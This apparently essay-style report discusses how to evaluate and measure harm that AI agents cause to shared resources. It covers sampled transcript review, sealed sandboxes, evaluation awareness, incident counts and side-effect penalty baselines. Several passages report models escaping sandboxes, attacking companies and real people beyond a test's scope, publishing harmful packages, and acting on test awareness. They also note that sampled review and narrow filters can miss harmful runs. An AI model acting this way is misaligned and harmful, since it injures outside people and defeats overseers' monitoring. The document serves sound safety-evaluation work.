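If each run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful run is about 1 per cent in 100 runs and 63 per cent in 10,000. Anthropic notes that developers run security tests many thousands of times. Before the July incidents, it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. If only one transcript shows harm and reviewers read one in a hundred, they have a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. Agents that exchange messages, as OpenAI's did, are not independent, so testers need to run them as a group.

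### What a sealed test leaves out

Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked outside testers to run security tests in a hardened sandbox that, by default, connects only to the model. This is sensible, but testers cannot find out whether agents would overload a package server if the sandbox doesn't have one. Siren has a similar limit because its weakened sandboxes run inside a second, hardened one, and the internet services outside them are simulated, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report.

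In another experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 task environments in which models had cheated or could have. It then put the model into scenarios based partly on the attack on Hugging Face, with a second language model simulating the result of every command. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. None of Anthropic's released models behaved as badly in the same scenarios. This is useful evidence about which actions the models take. But a command that would crash a real kernel has no such effect in this setup, and a crash appears in the results only if the second model writes one into its output.

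Testers can include shared services without reconnecting the sandbox to the internet. They can put a copy of the package server inside the sealed environment, along with a program that imitates the server's other users, and measure how long that program waits for packages. The copy's capacity needs to be scaled to the number of agents in the test, because ten agents will never overload a server built for thousands.

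The machine that runs a test can also change what testers conclude about a model. In Anthropic's study of infrastructure noise, changing only the sandboxes' resource limits changed models' scores on coding tests. A model may fail a task only because its program ran out of memory. Yan and colleagues found a related problem in Amazon's grading when they graded the same 500 reference solutions to programming tasks under different conditions. Fifteen solutions received different verdicts, 11 of them when outgoing traffic was blocked.

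Small differences between models therefore deserve little weight. Faisal reports that Anthropic's first test had more than 1,800 scenarios, so the gap between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent is about four scenarios. Noise of this size can't explain the fall from 39 per cent.

Testers also need to check that the conditions they record match the actual ones. At Amazon, six sandboxes were labeled as blocking outgoing traffic, but all six could reach the internet because the software that created them had never installed the block. Amazon now tests the network, the memory limit and several other settings from inside each grading sandbox before grading anything.

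A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. That is a serious gap in the evidence about whether a model will leave its sandbox, but it matters less for measuring ordinary resource use, since compiling a program takes the same memory whether or not the model suspects a test.

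### Losses to people outside the test

In its June progress report, METR (2026) rates AI incidents by overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and by deceptiveness. These scales help researchers judge an agent's alignment, but neither shows who lost what. Agents that overloaded a public registry with permitted requests could score close to zero on both.

A count made after the incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer to measuring harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a security test in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), in ways that affected real people and organisations. But because the figure counts runs, a run that bothered one person counts the same as one that harmed a thousand. It also leaves out harm from permitted actions.

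Control evaluations should measure harm directly instead of relying on what the model says about it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

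Investigators who search old records also find only the kinds of harm they search for. When Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, the first stage selected those with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, to Claude for review. This filter was reasonable for finding more break-ins, but it would probably have excluded the transcript of an offline agent that had slowed down other work on its machine.

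Anthropic's risk report has a similar limit, because its argument about harm covers only misalignment. Agents that overload a service while doing exactly what they were told are not misaligned, so neither the company's conclusion nor METR's qualified agreement applies to them.

A defender of these reports could reply that a narrow question is easier to answer well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, assesses only the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. Adding the price of memory chips to that assessment would not improve it. A single score combining a small risk of catastrophe with thousands of minor delays would also be useless for making decisions. Testers can avoid both problems by reporting each kind of harm separately and listing the kinds they left out.

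Developers add tests for outside harms, at least after an incident. In July, Mythos 5 published harmful material to public package registries. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a test for this behavior in the latest system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.

### Compared with what?

To score harm through a shared resource, testers need a baseline:

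harm = what others would have had without the system − what they had with it

They can observe only the second quantity. Suppose engineers wait 0.2 seconds for a package in the morning and 0.5 seconds in the afternoon, when a developer's agents start work. On days without agents, the afternoon wait is 0.4 seconds because more engineers are working then, so the agents added only 0.1 seconds, not the 0.3 seconds suggested by comparing mornings with afternoons. If the agents ran day and night, that comparison would not reveal their effect at all.

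The developer can measure a baseline on its own server by switching the agents off during randomly chosen hours. Because the hours are chosen at random, those with and without agents will be alike on average in every other way. Nobody can run this test on the world price of memory, so researchers have to estimate the baseline with a model, as PJM's market monitor does.

The comparison also has to remove every copy of the system at once, much as the monitor removes all the data centres together, because removing just one of the 1,000 runs only lowers demand from 200 to 199.8 per cent of capacity.

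Researchers worked on a version of the baseline problem in the late 2010s, when they were trying to stop reinforcement-learning agents from causing side effects. An agent rewarded only for reaching a door may break a vase that stands in its way. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability. Let c be the current state of the world and b the baseline state. Let R(x, s) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, from 0 if it is impossible to 1 if it is already there. The penalty is the average, over all states s, of

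max(0, R(b, s) − R(c, s))

Once the vase is broken, the agent can no longer reach any state with an intact vase, so R(c, s) is 0 for those states and the penalty is large. The penalty for moving a chair is small because the agent can move it back.

The choice of b matters a great deal. If b is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that people make, so it may stop somebody from eating their lunch. If b is instead the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent's help.

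Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli avoided this in a method they called attainable utility preservation. It compares each action a with doing nothing, written ∅, at that same moment:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ measures how well the agent could still achieve the i-th of several extra goals. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. In 2020 Turner and other colleagues used the method in SafeLife, a more complex game, and the agent completed its tasks with fewer side effects.

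Both penalties depend on what the agent itself could still do. Attainable utility preservation might discourage an agent from taking all of a machine's memory, because that changes its own options, but the penalty would not match the loss to other users. In 2021 Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues came closer to measuring that loss by rewarding an agent partly for how well others in its environment could expect to do afterwards.

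None of these formulas is easy to apply to a language model working on real computers, because nobody can list all the states or calculate how well every affected person will do. The work on baselines is more useful today because it gives testers reasons not to blame a system for changes others made, and to reject baselines the system can exploit.

### Measurements for four kinds of resource

| Resource | What to measure | Baseline | Practical today? |
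|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Peak use by all copies together; delay for other users | The same service with every copy switched off | Yes, on services the developer runs |
| Money | Spending by the agents and on them, as a share of the market | An estimate of the price without that spending | Spending, yes; price effects, only roughly |
| Human attention | Hours needed to deal with the output; waiting time for other work | Waiting time without the output | Yes for the developer's own staff; for others, only with their help |
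| Supply chains | Packages, data and reports released; who uses them | The same users without the release | Releases, yes; later effects, in part |

Computing is the easiest shared resource to start with, because the developer already has the records. Testers would simultaneously run as many agents as the developer plans to run, alongside a program that imitates the other users. To allow for hostile agents, they would repeat the measurement with every agent using its full quota. If the other users still get what they need, the result holds whatever the agents intend, as long as the quotas work.

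Spending is also easy to record, but its effect on prices is much harder to separate from the effect of everyone else's demand. A developer can report its share of purchases in a market, but attributing a precise price rise to one model would be misleading.

Testers can estimate the demand on maintainers' attention by timing the review of a sample of reports. Suppose a model produces 60 bug reports a week, and reviewers take an average of 40 minutes on each of 20 sampled reports. Reviewing all 60 would then take about 40 hours a week, not including time to write patches. Maintainers with 15 hours a week to spare could review 22 of them. The estimate has to include correct reports as well as mistaken ones. Only the maintainers know how much time they have, and some will not want to spend any of it answering a developer's questions.

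Supply chains are the hardest of the four to measure. A developer can count what its system publishes, and testers can set up a simulated package registry with simulated customers and count how many install a harmful package. Real download counts give a rougher estimate. For training data, researchers have no general test for traits that nobody has thought to look for.

Developers could begin by measuring computing use and their own reviewers' time. A useful result might be that with 1,000 copies running at full quota, other users waited at most 5 per cent longer for packages, reviewers needed 15 hours a week, and the agents published nothing. The testers would also state that they did not measure the effect on hardware prices.
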